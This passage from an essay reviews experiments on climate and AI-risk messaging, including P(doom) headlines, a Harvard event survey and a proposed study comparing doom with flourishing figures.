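The largest climate test shows most clearly why belief, policy support and action need to be measured separately. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short texts or exercises proposed by experts on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each person received one of the 11, except for a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone then completed the same four measures.

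| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | What raised it most | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Ratings, from 0 to 100, of how accurate four statements about climate change are | Describing disasters in the reader's own region and their effects on daily life | 2.3 points |
| Policy support | Agreement, from 0 to 100, with nine policies such as higher carbon taxes | Writing a letter for a young child to read as an adult | 2.6 points |
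| Sharing | Willingness to post a fact about food and emissions on social media | A "doom and gloom" text about the effects of climate change | 12.1% |
| Costly action | Up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, each of which paid for a real tree | Nothing | None |

The gloomy text increased sharing more than anything else, even among people who doubted climate change. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. The text also reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate.

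Tree planting may have fallen because reading about a planetary disaster made people feel that planting a tree was pointless. Participants may instead have run out of patience. The texts and exercises that reduced planting took the longest, and the tree task always came last. When the researchers adjusted for the time each one took, five of the 11 increased planting, but the gloomy text did not, and some of the negative effects remained. Half of all participants completed all eight pages of the task, so no message could have made them do more.

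The most hopeful text described successes of collective action, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, and none of the texts simply predicted a good future. The text about collective action raised policy support among people who already believed at least modestly in climate change, but it did not increase tree planting either.

If the same holds for AI messages, people will share the doom figure more than the good one. The coverage of Amodei's remarks is consistent with this, since his 25% made the headline and the 75% was often left out. But the gloomy climate text's effect on willingness to share was a poor predictor of its effects on the other outcomes, so the fact that P(doom) is well known does not show that it has led anyone to do more about the risk.

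In a linked experiment, academics and members of the public tried to predict how well each text would work in the United States. The academics predicted effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group predicted effects on tree planting better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing works. People who feel sure which AI headline would motivate the public are therefore probably overconfident.

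### Imagining the future

A more recent American experiment came closer to comparing doom with flourishing. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, randomly assigned 7,624 adults who believed in climate change to one of 17 exercises or to a control group. Four groups of about 375 people imagined a future in detail. Two imagined a bad future that people could have prevented, and two imagined a good future that climate action had brought about. In each pair, one group imagined living in that future and the other imagined a fictional character there.

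Both groups that imagined the bad future reported stronger intentions to act than the control group. Imagining oneself in that future had the largest effect of all 17 exercises, and also made people angrier, more afraid and more aware of risk. Neither group that imagined the good future differed significantly from the control group in its intentions.

This is some evidence for leading with the bad outcome, but weaker than it looks. One exercise can have a statistically significant effect and another not, even when the difference between their effects is small. The participants also imagined a future that people could have prevented, so the exercise combined a threat with the idea that action would have helped. A P(doom) given alone conveys only the threat. The study also measured what people intended to do, such as drive less or donate more, rather than what they did.

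Alarm and hope can also work together. In the exercise with the second-largest effect on intentions, participants wrote a letter to a child they knew about their efforts to leave behind a habitable planet. Writing the letter increased anger, hope and determination.

In *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior*, MacKinnon, Davis and Arnocky gave 140 North American adults invented environmental news that was either optimistic or pessimistic. The optimistic news increased both optimism and actual environmentally friendly behaviour. With so few people, the result could easily be a fluke, but it suggests that hopeful messages do not always make people complacent.

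### Alarming and cheerful headlines about AI

Experiments on AI messages have mostly tested stories and have not compared probabilities. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common worry that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. It reports three experiments, run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read only about its present harms or only about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

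The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. Participants rated how likely AI was to cause the problem "or be capable of causing" it, so the ratings mix what AI could do with what it probably will do, while P(doom) is only about what it will do.

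The experiments showed no consistent sign of distraction. In the first, the existential headlines slightly increased the belief that AI could cause present harms. The best evidence for distraction came from the second, in which people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. The effect did not appear in the third, larger experiment, where every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

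So people can worry about both, and the fear of distraction is a weak reason for individuals to stop quoting P(doom). Governments and research funders may be different, because money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

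These experiments come close to comparing doom with a good outcome, because one group read only about existential risk and another only about benefits. But the positive headlines described what AI can do well rather than giving a probability of lasting flourishing. Hoes and Gilardi also set out to test distraction, and their main results are about perceptions. The first two experiments included a petition for responsible AI development, so the design could be adapted to measure action.

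Another experiment suggests that the content of a text affects readers' views of AI more than its phrasing. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 815 Americans recruited online between January and May 2026. Most read about language models or recommendation systems, in wording that either made the systems sound human ("how they think") or avoided doing so. The wording had little or no effect on views about losing control of AI, jobs, safety testing or AI's overall impact. A separate group of 97 read excerpts from published articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared it with nuclear weapons, and their views changed substantially.

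The researchers included the alarming articles to check that one reading session could change opinions at all, and they included no hopeful equivalent. Readers may also have guessed what the articles were meant to do. Still, the contrast is relevant to headline figures. Human-sounding language is different from a gain or loss frame, but if wording in general has small effects, replacing "10% doom" with "90% no doom" may change little, and a figure about flourishing would have more effect because it brings up something new.

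A German survey had similar results. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked a representative sample of 1,100 people about 71 things that AI might do or cause in the next decade. Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. Perceived benefits and risks together accounted for 96.4% of the differences in overall value, and benefits counted for more than risks. Perceived likelihood was not significantly related to overall value.

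That makes sense, because a person can think mass unemployment terrible whether its probability is 5% or 50%. It suggests that the outcome named in a headline figure may affect attitudes to AI more than the number does, so "a 20% chance of flourishing" might make AI sound attractive even though 20% is low. This is a guess, because the survey did not test headline figures, and a correlation across scenarios cannot show what would happen if someone read a different number.

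### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is one of the few studies to measure how people's probability of doom changes after they hear arguments for it. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

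The mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%.

Newcomers changed most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
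|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This fits Bernauer and McGrath's idea that people who have heard the arguments before are less likely to change their minds. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who found the talk surprising may have concluded that they had known little beforehand. The fall among experts comes from two people.

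Before the event, 93% of this self-selected audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study also had no control group. Random changes of mind would not explain why 29 people raised their estimates and only six lowered them. A wish to agree with the speaker might explain some of the difference, although the answers were anonymous. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study themselves.

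The study also cannot show that alarm persuades better than hope. An equally good talk on how AI could lead to flourishing might have raised people's estimates of the chance of a good outcome by as much, but the survey had no question about good outcomes. The event increased the share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority from 73% to 85%, but the researchers did not measure what participants did afterwards.

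### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have compared a P(doom) figure with a good-outcome figure. It would not be hard to run one. AI Impacts' 2023 survey supplies real numbers, so nobody would have to deceive the participants. Each of six groups could read a short text about AI of the same length, and five of the texts would include a forecast:

| Group | What its text contains |
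|---|---|
| Control | No forecast |
| Doom | AI researchers see a 9% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction |
| No doom | They see a 91% chance of avoiding an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction |
| Good outcome | They see a 23% chance of an extremely good outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing |
| Both | They see a 9% chance of the extremely bad outcome and a 23% chance of the extremely good one |
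| Full distribution | The chances are 23% extremely good, 29% on balance good, 21% neutral, 18% on balance bad and 9% extremely bad |

Any difference between the doom and no-doom groups would come from the wording, and comparing the shorter versions with the full distribution would show how much each one misleads people. For example, the researchers could ask everyone afterwards what chance the survey gave to each of the five outcomes. Some people who read only the 23% might assume the other 77% was doom, and some who read only the 9% might assume the other 91% was good.

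One forecast would not be enough, because 23% is low and might alarm people. A second version could use Amodei's 25% and 75%. The no-doom and good-outcome groups would then both see 75%, so any difference between them would come from naming a good outcome instead of the absence of a bad one.

The researchers would need to measure three things:

- **Belief.** Participants would give their own chances for all five outcomes, on the same form in every group, because the number of options affects the answers.
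- **Policy support.** Questions about paying for safety research, slowing AI development and subsidising AI companies should be separate, since a hopeful figure could raise support for the last and lower it for the others.
- **Costly action.** Participants could give up part of their payment to an organisation that works on AI safety, or do dull work that earns it a donation, as in the tree-planting test.

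Half the participants should do the costly task first, so that not everyone does it when tired at the end of the survey. A second survey a month later would show whether any effects lasted. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could add up when people see the same language repeatedly, so another version of the study could send participants a figure every week.

The experiment would have to be large. If researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, they need approximately:

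people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100 has a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 1,450 people per group to detect a difference of 2.6 points, the best result for policy support in the 63-country test. Six groups would need about 8,700 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited over their three experiments. With 30 people per group, as Morton and colleagues probably had, the smallest detectable difference is about 18 points by the same formula. Detecting differences in how people react, for instance between those who fear AI and those who don't, would require still larger samples.

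### People who already work on AI risk

The people who quote P(doom) most often are the least likely to learn from a new headline figure. A researcher who has spent years on AI safety has usually seen many estimates and has one of their own. No experiment seems to have tested whether a hopeful figure would make that person work harder, choose a different project or stay in the field longer, which is a separate question from how it would affect the public.

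*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came fairly close to comparing hopeful and alarming messages about AI. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly gave each of them one of four readings: a summary of alignment fears by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. None of the readings was a hopeful account of the future. Only about 9% of the respondents worked on AI safety, so at most two or three people from that group would have read each text.

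Before the readings, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. An alarming message therefore has room to change minds among academics and people in industry, but very little among safety researchers, who would learn nothing new from one that merely repeats the danger.

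The closest climate evidence comes from Sinclair and colleagues, whose participants all already believed in climate change. Telling them how much particular actions would reduce emissions made them think the actions mattered more, but did not strengthen their intentions to act. Choosing an action and planning how to carry it out did strengthen their intentions. If people who work on AI risk are similar, a colleague's probability may motivate them less than a clear next step, whether it is the probability of doom or of a good outcome. But the participants were ordinary Americans thinking about changes such as driving less, and they are not much like researchers who have built careers on a problem.

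Hope may also keep insiders working. If others are like Yudkowsky, who worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, a 40% chance of flourishing might motivate them more than a 5% chance would. It might also lead them to shift from preventing a takeover to improving the world that survives.

Experiments on insiders would have to be different because there are few insiders. With the 59 people who shared their answers at the Summit on Existential Security, researchers could detect only differences of about 18 points or more, as in the small climate experiments. Organisations that recruit people to the field could test the messages more easily. For example, one that advertises AI safety jobs by email could randomly send half its readers an advertisement that opens with the risk of catastrophe and the other half one that opens with the chance of flourishing, then count the applications.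 Applying for a job takes much more effort than stating an intention, but the test would miss people already in the field who are deciding whether to leave.
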